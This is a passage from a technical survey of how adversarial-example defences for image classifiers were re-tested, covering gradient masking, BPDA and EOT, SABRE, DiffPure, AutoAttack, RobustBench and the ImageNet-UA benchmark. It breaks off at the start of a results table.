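Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to all nine papers accepted at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2018 that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without a proof. In most re-tests the attackers choose their targets, so this result is better evidence of how common the problem was. In the table, a dash means that Athalye and colleagues quote no comparable claim.

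| Defence | Data | Claimed accuracy under attack | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Compression, rounding, cropping, quilting and pixel dropping | ImageNet | over 60% for the best | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Switching off random units | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
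| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | – | 55% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | – | 47% |

Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. Six of those failed completely, and Defense-GAN failed in part. The other two were the forms of adversarial training at the bottom of the table, and their claims survived.

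The PixelDefend result is particularly convincing because Uesato and colleagues got almost the same figure, about 10%, with an attack that uses no gradients. If the BPDA result had been a fluke, or if BPDA had missed many adversarial examples, the two attacks would probably have given different figures.

Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found that the network can itself produce adversarial examples. A perfect version of the defence would leave these unchanged for the classifier to mislabel, so in principle the defence offers no protection. The real version only approximates the closest image, and this imprecision kept its accuracy at 55%.

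The original papers contained warning signs. The thermometer model kept 80% accuracy under its designers' attack, which had full access to the model. Its accuracy fell to 67% on adversarial images made on an ordinary adversarially trained network, even though that attack had no access to the thermometer model. In the re-test, thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored 30%, well below adversarial training alone, because the network had learned to resist only the weak attack it was trained against.

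A narrower claim for the quilting defence may still hold. Its designers attributed its strength to the attacker not knowing the random choices, and Athalye and colleagues accept that it may do better against someone who doesn't know exactly how the quilting works.

### Thirteen defences with better tests

By 2020 BPDA and EOT were standard tools, and most designers of defences had at least tried an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues still weakened all thirteen defences they examined, most of them to the level of an undefended or baseline model. They chose papers that each illustrated a different idea, so their results can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the field. But they fixed the list before they knew the results and reported every case. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks worked.

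Many of the original adaptive tests left out part of the system. In seven of the thirteen cases, the new attack succeeded by including as much of the defence as possible, especially its preprocessing. In five cases, the loss used in the original test did not reliably indicate whether an attack would succeed. A better search method also mattered in five cases.

One of these five defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the gradient at one point is, by design, a poor guide to how the model behaves a short distance away. An attacker can instead use the model's scores at many nearby points to estimate the direction in which to change the image.

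Three defences had the same flaw as thermometer encoding. Their designers added adversarial training but trained against an attack that the defence disrupts. Tramèr and colleagues found many such combinations less robust than adversarial training alone. They conclude only that nobody had tested the underlying ideas well enough to know whether they have any value.

### Four versions of SABRE

SABRE filters an image and then passes it to an adversarially trained classifier. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted it for 2024. Its designers claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%, with perturbations limited to 8/255. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) broke the published code by changing one line. The designers released new code three times, and each time he broke it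 with another one-line change.

| Code | What stopped the attack | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA replaced the filter's real gradient with the identity | Remove BPDA | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second version | A new rounding step had a gradient that pointed backwards | Add BPDA | 0% on CIFAR-10, about 79% on MNIST |
| Third version | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Leave out the rounding during the attack | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
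| Fourth version | Unknown; PGD raised accuracy to 100% | Reverse the sign of the step size | 4% |

The original bug is the opposite of the rounding problem. SABRE's filter had a usable gradient, but the evaluation code discarded it and used a crude approximation instead. BPDA strengthens an attack when the true gradient is useless, but weakens it when the true gradient is usable.

The second version was meant to make rounding differentiable. Its function had a gradient, but the gradient was negative almost everywhere, so an attacker who followed it moved away from the adversarial examples. Some robustness survived only on MNIST, where SABRE turned every pixel fully black or fully white. This removes many small changes, because most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white. But Carlini's attack succeeded on 21% of the images, compared with a published 13% for black-and-white rounding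 alone, so SABRE seems to have added nothing or slightly reduced robustness.

The third version contained the eight-level rounding worked through above, and it appeared to be 90% accurate under PGD. Carlini ran the attack without the rounding, then put the rounding back for the final test. This is cruder than BPDA, which keeps the rounding in the forward pass, but it still broke the defence.

The fourth version is harder to interpret. Carlini offers no firm explanation of why the gradients pointed the wrong way, and says the designers did not check the adversarial images he sent them. His attack on the second version also has a weakness, because he had to train the CIFAR-10 model himself. The third attack doesn't have this weakness, because the designers had released their own model by then.

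#### The designers' reply

SABRE's designers replied to an advance copy of Carlini's criticisms of their evaluation. They had written that SABRE was about as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones. By "adaptive" they meant using whichever existing attack works best on each image, chosen from FGSM, PGD, PGD with EOT, C&W and AutoAttack. They considered an attack designed specifically against SABRE "outside the scope of the paper" and left it for future work.

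The SABRE paper's use of "adaptive" is a little less odd than it sounds. Taking the worst result for each image is good practice, and Athalye and colleagues recommend it in the passage where they call for adaptive attacks. But that passage uses "adaptive" in the usual sense, for an attack built against one finished defence. Carlini objects that the SABRE paper never stated its own definition, and repeats his earlier point that hundreds of defences already survive a fixed list of attacks.

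Another dispute was about results that looked impossible. On a speech dataset, SABRE was 83.57% accurate without an attack and 95.68% accurate under 20 steps of PGD. The designers explained that SABRE filters noisy inputs more strongly and that even clean recordings contain noise. This might explain the numbers, but they still don't measure robustness, because an attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so true accuracy under attack can't exceed accuracy without one.

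SABRE also scored 92.66% in one test with a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn any picture uniformly grey. Its designers accepted that such a change exists but answered that no particular attack is guaranteed to find it. That is correct, so the score reflected the weakness of the attack rather than the robustness of the model. The designers also said that attacks without gradients fell outside their threat model. Carlini replied that anyone who can compute gradients can also choose to ignore them, which seems decisive.

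### Purification by diffusion

Carlini is an author of all three of these re-tests. The work on diffusion models comes from other groups, and it concerns a much more serious defence. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie, Guo and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which adds random noise to the image and then has a diffusion model remove it. If ε is fresh Gaussian noise, the noisy image is

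$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon$$

where a smaller α means more noise. On CIFAR-10, with the usual noise schedule, the standard deviation of the noise is about 40/255, five times the largest change that an attacker may make. The noise should drown the attack, and the diffusion model should then restore a normal-looking picture.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise never widens the gap between the distributions of clean and adversarial images. But the defence has to stop adding noise early, because too much erases the object as well as the adversarial perturbation, and the theorem doesn't show that the gap has closed by then.

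"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" made a serious attempt to test its defence, DiffPure, against adaptive attacks. An ordinary gradient calculation takes too much memory because it stores every denoising step. The paper instead used the adjoint method, which needs little memory because it recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, and averaged over 20 random draws. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, DiffPure scored 70.64% on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size that used no extra data. Under BPDA with EOT it scored 81.40%, compared with the 9% the paper lists for PixelDefend.

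When Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier, but in hindsight the drop could equally have meant that randomness was interfering with the attack.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that the adjoint method gave inaccurate gradients, because although exact in theory, it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. They instead computed gradients through a process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and so fits in memory. The attacked image still had to fool the full defence. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 74.38% with adjoint gradients to 46.84%. The accuracy of GDMP, a similar defence that steers the denoising to keep the result close to the input, fell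 from 75.59% with BPDA to 24.06%. A third purifier, DISCO, dropped from 47.18% to 0% accuracy.

BPDA, the standard tool for testing input transformations, badly overstated DiffPure's robustness in these tests, leaving it at 81.45% accuracy under attack. A diffusion model is itself a neural network, and an attacker can steer its output, but BPDA discards the information needed to do that when it replaces the model with the identity. AutoAttack was also weaker than PGD, leaving DiffPure at 63.60%. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's trouble with these defences to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness.

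Later re-tests with better gradients gave results close to Lee and Kim's. *ADBM* (2024), which used PGD with full gradients and many random draws, puts DiffPure at 45.83%.

### Repeated submissions and faulty gradients

None of these figures account for an attacker submitting the same image repeatedly to a randomised defence. If an image has a 10% chance of fooling the system each time, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

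In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore scored each image on ten draws. They also argued that EOT can fail against such random defences. Suppose that brightening a pixel fools the classifier on half the draws and darkening it works on the other half. The gradients cancel, so the attack leaves the pixel unchanged, even though either change would work half the time. Their attack estimates which draws share a weakness, gives those draws more weight in the average, and repeats the estimate at each step. Under this attack, DiffPure classified 42.54% of draws correctly on average, but it classified all ten correctly for only 22.66% of images. The attack did not cause all of these failures, because DiffPure also got at least one of ten draws wrong on 23% of unaltered images.

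Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found that much of the attack software was computing the wrong gradients. To save memory, the software keeps only the intermediate images and recalculates everything else when it works backwards to compute the gradient. The recalculation has to match the original exactly. In code built on a common library, the original calculation and the recalculation could store the time variable in different number formats, and the rounding differences accumulated. At DiffPure's standard setting, in a test on one image, the resulting error was as large as the gradient. They also found an error in the code for DiffHammer. As with SABRE, the bugs made the defence look better without stopping the program from running.

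The table gives results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The tests on ten draws used a larger classifier than the others, and each group used a few hundred images, so differences of two or three points mean little.

| Re-test | Image counts as correct if the classifier is right on | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, adjoint gradients | One draw | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, gradients from a shorter process | One draw | 46.84% |
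| Kassis and colleagues, corrected gradients | One draw | 48.05% |
| Wang and colleagues, DiffHammer | All of ten draws | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues, corrected gradients | All of ten draws | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues, corrected gradients | Most of ten draws | 39.45% |

Kassis and colleagues conclude that ordinary averaging works well once the gradients are right, and their evidence mostly supports this. When they re-ran DiffHammer with corrected gradients, 10.16% of images survived all ten draws, compared with 17.19% under the ordinary attack. They attribute the difference to chance, although 18 images out of 256 is rather a lot for that. Under a majority vote, however, the two attacks differed by only three images, and against GDMP the ordinary attack was clearly better by that measure.

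The largest correction concerned MimicDiffusion, which generates a picture from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. The attack software had left the guide out of its gradient calculation, so it had no meaningful gradient to follow, and the reported accuracy was 92.67%. With the guide included, 2.73% of images were classified correctly in all 128 draws, and 25.78% were classified correctly by majority vote.

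The number of random draws is another weak point in these tests. In an experiment on one image, Kassis and colleagues found that the gradient estimate kept improving until they averaged about 64 draws, well above the 10 and 20 used in the tests of *MANI-Pure* and *NADD*. Using fewer draws doesn't necessarily invalidate a test, since Lee and Kim got their 46.84% with 20 draws and 200 steps.

### What remains of DiffPure's claim

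DiffPure has held up better than rounding and random resizing did. The 2018 attack on random resizing fooled the classifier on all ten draws, while the best L∞ attacks on DiffPure succeed on only some. If the system purifies each image ten times and takes a majority vote, it still classifies about 39% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, whereas an undefended network would score close to zero. On ImageNet at 4/255, one classifier scored 29.69% with a vote over eight draws, compared with the 44.39% originally claimed for a single draw. All of these figures are upper bounds on robustness, because a stronger attack could lower them.

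In the one-draw test, however, DiffPure went from five points ahead of the best comparable adversarially trained network to 17 points behind it. Combining DiffPure with adversarial training doesn't seem to help much. When Wang and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network that was 60.0% accurate on its own, average accuracy under the strongest attack dropped to 51.75%. Nie and colleagues had reported that such combinations improved robustness.

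The L2 claim has held up better. At the usual budget of 0.5, Lee and Kim measured 79.45% with PGD, about the same as the original result, and Wang and colleagues measured 74.49%. But only 41.41% of images survived all ten draws, and Kassis and colleagues did not repeat the L2 tests with corrected gradients. Whether one draw or ten is the fairer test depends on whether an attacker can try again, as someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter usually can.

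DiffPure keeps very little of its robustness when attacks aren't limited by an Lp norm. Ordinary attacks change neighbouring pixels in unrelated ways, and the noise DiffPure adds easily hides such changes. Kassis and colleagues adapted a method for removing watermarks that spreads each change smoothly over the surrounding pixels. They limited the changes with a learned measure of how different two pictures look, instead of a norm. Even with a majority vote, DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. An attack outside the L∞ budget doesn't refute the L∞ claim, but it is strong evidence against the broader claim that purification protects classifiers from unanticipated threats.

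Newer purifiers may do better. *TARO* (2026) tests several purifiers against this smooth attack on CIFAR-10. A version of DiffPure scored 0%, while TARO and another recent method stayed substantially more robust. TARO's designers ran the test themselves, with 20 draws per step, and it took so much computation that they used only 64 images. With so few images, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 12 points either way, and that margin doesn't account for a stronger attack.

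## Adversarial training and the standard attack suite

Adversarial training has kept more of its claimed robustness under re-testing than any other defence that comes without a proof. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues write in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) that all other such defences were eventually broken "without exception". That is slightly too strong, because DiffPure still classifies some images correctly under the best attacks, but only adversarial training has kept nearly all of its claimed robustness through several rounds of re-testing.

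The simplicity of adversarial training probably explains much of this. An adversarially trained network is an ordinary network with different weights. The designer adds no rounding, random noise or denoiser that could interfere with an attacker's gradients.

The same simplicity let researchers settle on a fixed test. If every network has usable gradients, researchers can test them all with one attack, and for several years that attack was PGD with a preset step size. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed replacing PGD with AutoAttack, a stronger fixed test that runs four algorithms with the same settings on every model. They had found that even designers who tried to follow the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues could get their evaluations wrong.

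### Two faults in PGD

Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its loss. In their tests the loss levelled off after a few steps, so running PGD for longer added little. Their replacement, APGD, starts with steps of 2ε, which let it search everywhere within the budget, and then shortens them. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and that check didn't change the step size. After each halving, the search restarts from the best image so far.

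The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. When p is very close to 1, the gradient almost vanishes. For example, if a model gives the correct class a score of 10 and two other classes scores of 8 and 2, p is 0.88. Multiplying every score by 100 never changes the predicted label, but it brings p so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then stops working because it relies on that gradient, even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

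Croce and Hein therefore introduced another loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, DLR is −0.25 both before and after the multiplication. Unlike cross-entropy, DLR has a threshold at zero. It is positive only when another class scores higher than the correct one, so an attack that makes it positive has always caused a misclassification.

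The loss mattered more than the step size. Croce and Hein averaged robust accuracy over 43 networks trained to resist L∞ changes. With cross-entropy loss, the most successful version of ordinary PGD left the average at 54.84%. Switching to APGD lowered it to 54.00%, while keeping PGD and switching to the DLR loss lowered it to 50.47%. Making both changes lowered it to 48.53%.

### Four attacks with fixed settings

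AutoAttack runs APGD twice, once with cross-entropy and once with DLR. The DLR version attacks each image nine times, targeting each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. Outside MNIST, targeting particular classes beat an untargeted attack on 35 of 36 models, by up to 12 points.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and it can work on some models with masked gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail to break it.

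The table gives Croce and Hein's results for five CIFAR-10 networks, as percentages of images classified correctly. The L∞ budget is 8/255 or very slightly less.

| Defence | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 56.43 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
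| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

For the Mądry and TRADES networks, the three gradient-based attacks give results within about two points of each other, and running all four attacks is barely more effective than running the best one alone. An evaluator would expect this if the gradients are sound.

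Adversarial interpolation and bilateral adversarial training are also variants of adversarial training, but testing them with attacks that use cross-entropy loss overstates their robustness by 30 points or more. Their gradients are evidently masked, at least for that loss. The good record of adversarial training therefore applies only to versions that train against a strong attack such as PGD, not to every defence that uses the name.

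Square Attack was by far the best of the four on k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that deliberately makes its gradients unreliable, while FAB failed on it completely. Square was also the strongest on most of the MNIST networks. APGD with DLR was the most dependable overall, as it was never more than 12 points worse than the best of the four, while each of the others was at least 59 points worse on some model.

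### More than fifty models re-tested

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For the 49 models without randomness, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in every case but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the designers had obtained by running PGD for 200 steps from 180 starting points.

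Randomised defences did worse. AutoAttack lowered all nine of their published figures, seven by more than 10 points, and one fell from 47.6% to 9.92%. Where needed, the attack averaged its gradients over 20 random draws.

AutoAttack needed no tuning for any of these models and, on average, used about as much computation as the original evaluations, so the designers could have run a much better test with similar resources. The re-test also changed the ranking of the defences. Adversarial interpolation's reported score was over 20 points higher than that of the network of Mądry and colleagues, but it finished nearly eight points behind.

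AutoAttack's score is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, but certificates for two networks show that it is close to the true value. One MNIST network scored 93.96% under AutoAttack, and its robust accuracy is provably at least 93.32%. RobustBench, the public ranking of defences, lists a small CIFAR-10 network with 32.64% under AutoAttack and a provable 32.24%. The designers trained both networks to be easy to certify, which may also make them easier to attack thoroughly, so the gap could be wider for other networks.

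### RobustBench and its exclusions

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned the re-test into a permanent ranking. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted models instead of relying on the designers' figures. The L∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has an L2 budget of 0.5. Separate rankings cover noise, blur and other damage not caused by an attacker.

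Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model:

- Models with zero gradients, such as those that round their inputs, need an attack like BPDA, which someone has to fit to each defence.
- Randomised models can give different answers for the same image, which changes the meaning of robust accuracy and makes standard attacks much weaker.
- Models that solve an optimisation problem for every image make gradients very hard or expensive to compute.

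Croce and colleagues argue that these kinds of defences often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They accept that the exclusions may bias the ranking, and offer to lift them if someone develops a reliable standard test.

The ranking excludes most of the input transformations that designers have proposed, including thermometer encoding, random resizing and DiffPure. It also excludes detectors, because it assumes that a model always returns a label. So although nearly all the leading entries use adversarial training, the evidence that it beats the excluded defences comes from re-tests of those defences, not from the ranking.

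The ranking also tests each network on the kind of change its designers trained it to resist. Croce and colleagues chose this to keep comparisons fair, but a high rank is therefore little evidence of robustness to other attack types. Their 2020 plans listed patches, sparse changes, combinations of norms and unforeseen changes as possible additions. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted four rankings with an attacker, all of which measured changes in L∞ or L2.

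AutoAttack warns that its evaluation may be unreliable if Square Attack lowers a model's accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have run. A drop that large probably means something is wrong with the gradients. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of a model defended with k-Winners-Take-All, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once. According to its RobustBench entry, an adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of a different network with the same defence to 0.16%.

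### The current scores

In April 2026, the top L∞ score for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench was 73.71%, set in 2024 by the scaling study of Bartoldson and colleagues. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues is still listed at 44.04%. Much of the 30-point gain seems to have come from more training data. The best networks were trained on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images as well as the 50,000 real ones. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the attack has to run throughout, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) gives this as the reason it is hard to scale up.

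The highest published CIFAR-10 score seems to be 74.97%, and it isn't on the leaderboard. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports this score for a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it for 10,000 passes, and it also classified 95.76% of unaltered images correctly.

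On ImageNet, with the smaller budget of 4/255, the leaderboard record was just under 60% in mid-2024. Researchers in other areas use this ranking to decide which networks count as robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) took 17 of its networks from the top 24 in February 2025.

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard may no longer reflect the field, since Bunzel found that none of its 98 robust L∞ models dates from after 2024. Bunzel also found that these models are, on average, 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than undefended models of the same or a closely related design. The ten most robust do better, averaging 93.65%, but the best undefended model reaches 99.5%.

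### What a common test gains, and where it fails

When every defence faces the same test, a reader can compare two of them without asking who ran the attack or how hard they tried. Anyone can also run AutoAttack to check a claim, which makes exaggerated claims like those Croce and Hein found in 2020 difficult to sustain. For standard adversarial training, the scores have held up well. RobustBench lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved for each model, next to the AutoAttack score. In the April 2026 version, the two figures differ by more than one point for only four of the 98 models. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the figures can differ only if somebody has tried a better attack, and for many models perhaps nobody has.

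Three of those four models add something to an adversarially trained network that was already on the leaderboard. The table compares each with its base network and includes a similar case from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking.

| Addition | Base network, AutoAttack | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse (CIFAR-10, 2024 base) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
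| MeanSparse (CIFAR-10, 2023 base) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse (CIFAR-100) | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable neural ODE (CIFAR-10) | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the addition appeared to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but under a better attack the modified network was slightly less robust than its base. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal features, and attackers got past it by combining APGD with BPDA. Against the neural ODE, it helped to make adversarial images on the base network and try them on the modified one. AutoAttack did not show its warning for any of the MeanSparse networks.

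An improvement of one or two percentage points under AutoAttack is weak evidence of robustness when the new component could affect the gradients. People also keep citing the AutoAttack figure after someone has lowered it. Bunzel names the first MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, although the leaderboard ranks it second because its figure was later lowered to 73.10%.

Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, called it a "minimal test" for new defences. The maintainers of RobustBench describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as "complementary", and think nobody can standardise adaptive attacks because each is made for one defence. Designers of defences often treat the suite as more conclusive than that. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, for example, calls it "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark",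 and none of the paper's other tests is adaptive.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

A 2024 defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere seemed to offer high robustness without adversarial training. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and gives all of them to one network. Extra classifiers read the network's intermediate layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores. CrossMax shifts each layer's scores so that the layer's top class gets zero, then shifts each class's scores so that its best layer gets zero. For each class, it returns the third-highest score across layers, so one very confident layer can't determine the answer alone.

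The designers claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. They also ran an unusual test, an attack with no size limit that started from a blank picture and targeted "cat". The result had cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful and the attack was working.

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its published code and built up an attack in stages. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images.

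| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, but run on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These techniques all existed already. The one that most improved the attack on CIFAR-10 was to make the adversarial images with CrossMax left out, then test them on the full defence. This helped because CrossMax had been masking the gradients.

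Zhang and colleagues report that AutoAttack had a 52% success rate on CIFAR-100 and their own adaptive attack had a rate of over 85%. Both figures include the images that the network gets wrong without any attack, which make up over a third of the test images. Among the images it normally gets right, AutoAttack fooled about a quarter and the adaptive attack nearly four fifths, a larger difference than between the overall rates.

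The defence is randomised, so RobustBench would not have ranked it. But in 2020 Croce and Hein had described AutoAttack as suitable for randomised defences, so designers who relied on that description had some excuse.

The first version of the re-test was wrong. Its attack ran in several stages and measured changes from the previous stage's result instead of the original image, so some changes were ten times larger than the defence's budget allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. In the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images and checked them with a separate program.

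### Dummy classes

RobustBench's three exclusions would not obviously rule out a defence that uses dummy classes, since such a network can have ordinary gradients, no randomness and no optimisation at prediction time. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence in which a network for K classes has 2K outputs, so that every real class has a dummy partner. During training, the network learns to classify clean images of cats as "cat" and adversarial ones as "dummy cat". If it picks "dummy cat" at prediction time, the system reports "cat".

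Suppose the scores for an image are 5 for "cat", 3 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog". An ordinary attack tries to get any other output above "cat", and the training has made "dummy cat" the easiest one to raise. The attack might end with 1 for "cat", 6 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog". It has reached its goal, but the system still answers "cat". To cause a real error, the attacker has to satisfy

$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+K\}} z_i$$

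where y is the true class and y + K is its dummy partner. DAWA pushes down both scores, and adjusts the weight it gives to each as the search goes on. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reduced the measured robustness of a leading dummy-class defence from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52%.

In another comparison, a version of DAWA with only 100 steps cut a dummy-class network's accuracy to 35.60%, while AutoAttack left it at 56.80%. DAWA's advantage therefore did not come from more computing power. AutoAttack searched efficiently, but its objective was wrong for this defence. Carlini and Wagner had dealt with a similar problem in 2017, when they attacked detectors that add an extra class for adversarial images. An evaluator who read how the defence turns its outputs into labels could have seen what to change in the attack.

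Yu and colleagues suggest that the defence was deliberately built to exploit AutoAttack's objective, but the design doesn't prove that. Sending adversarial images to a separate output is also a plausible way to make training easier, and the defence's designers may have trusted the standard test.

### Attack ensembles with an adjustable cost

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed ensembles of minimum-norm attacks as a replacement for AutoAttack, which uses a single perturbation budget and a fixed amount of computation. Their tests cover the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms, and an evaluator can choose how much computation to use.

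To choose the attacks, they ran seven algorithms on 17 defended networks and recorded the smallest change that any algorithm found for each image. They then built each ensemble step by step, adding the attack, or the extra running time for an attack, that brought the results closest to these smallest changes for the least computation. The resulting ensembles use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the network per image, compared with up to 7,566 for AutoAttack.

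On 13 networks not used in the selection, the largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 in L∞, 12 in L2 and all 13 in L1. The differences in L∞ were very small. AutoAttack already scored between 98.3% and 99.7% there, on a scale where 100% means matching the best result of the whole pool at every budget. In L2 its score fell as low as 93.7%, compared with 98.4% for the new ensemble on the same network. The scale somewhat favours the new ensembles, because their own algorithms define what counts as 100%.

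For adversarially trained networks in L∞, AutoAttack was already nearly as good as a much larger pool of attacks. The new method's main advantages there are the full curve and the choice of how much compute to use. It is less likely to help with defences like CrossMax or dummy classes, because its ensembles target the same kind of misclassification as AutoAttack. All seven of its algorithms also follow gradients, so it has no equivalent of Square Attack for cases where gradients are misleading.

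## Testing defences on attack types they were not built for

RobustBench tests each network on the kind of change its designers trained it to resist, so its scores can't show what happens when an attacker tries something else. To measure this, Kang, Sun and colleagues trained 48 networks against eight attack types at a range of budgets, then attacked them with all eight (*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, 2019). They used photographs from a hundred-class subset of ImageNet.

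Three of the eight attack types change pixel values within a limit measured in L1, L2 or L∞. Elastic warps the picture by moving its pixels along a smooth field of small displacements. Kang and colleagues invented the other four. JPEG alters the wave patterns that a compressed image file stores, Gabor covers the picture with a wavy texture, and Fog and Snow add weather. The attacker uses gradients to find the most damaging version of each, for example by choosing how bright each snowflake is. The resulting snow is lighter than random snow but causes the networks to make more mistakes.

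### How ImageNet-UA scores a network

Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, gives a network a score called UAR for each attack type. If A is the attack type and ε₁ to ε₆ are six budgets for it, then

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the network's accuracy under attack. ATA is the best accuracy that Kang and colleagues could reach at that budget by adversarial training on A. Suppose networks trained on A score 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 15% at the six budgets, and the network under test scores 75%, 60%, 40%, 20%, 5% and 0%. The sums are 300 and 200, so the tested network's UAR is 67. A score of 100 would mean it does as well overall as the networks trained on A.

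The score covers six budgets because results at a single budget can mislead. A network that Kang and colleagues trained on L2 changes seemed to resist small warps well, but tests with large warps showed that its robustness had not carried over.

The overall score, mUAR, is the mean UAR across L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. Designers may train on L∞ and L2, but Kang and colleagues ask them to keep those six for testing. The table gives some of the results, with budgets on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255.

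| Training | Accuracy without attack | L∞ score | L2 score | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
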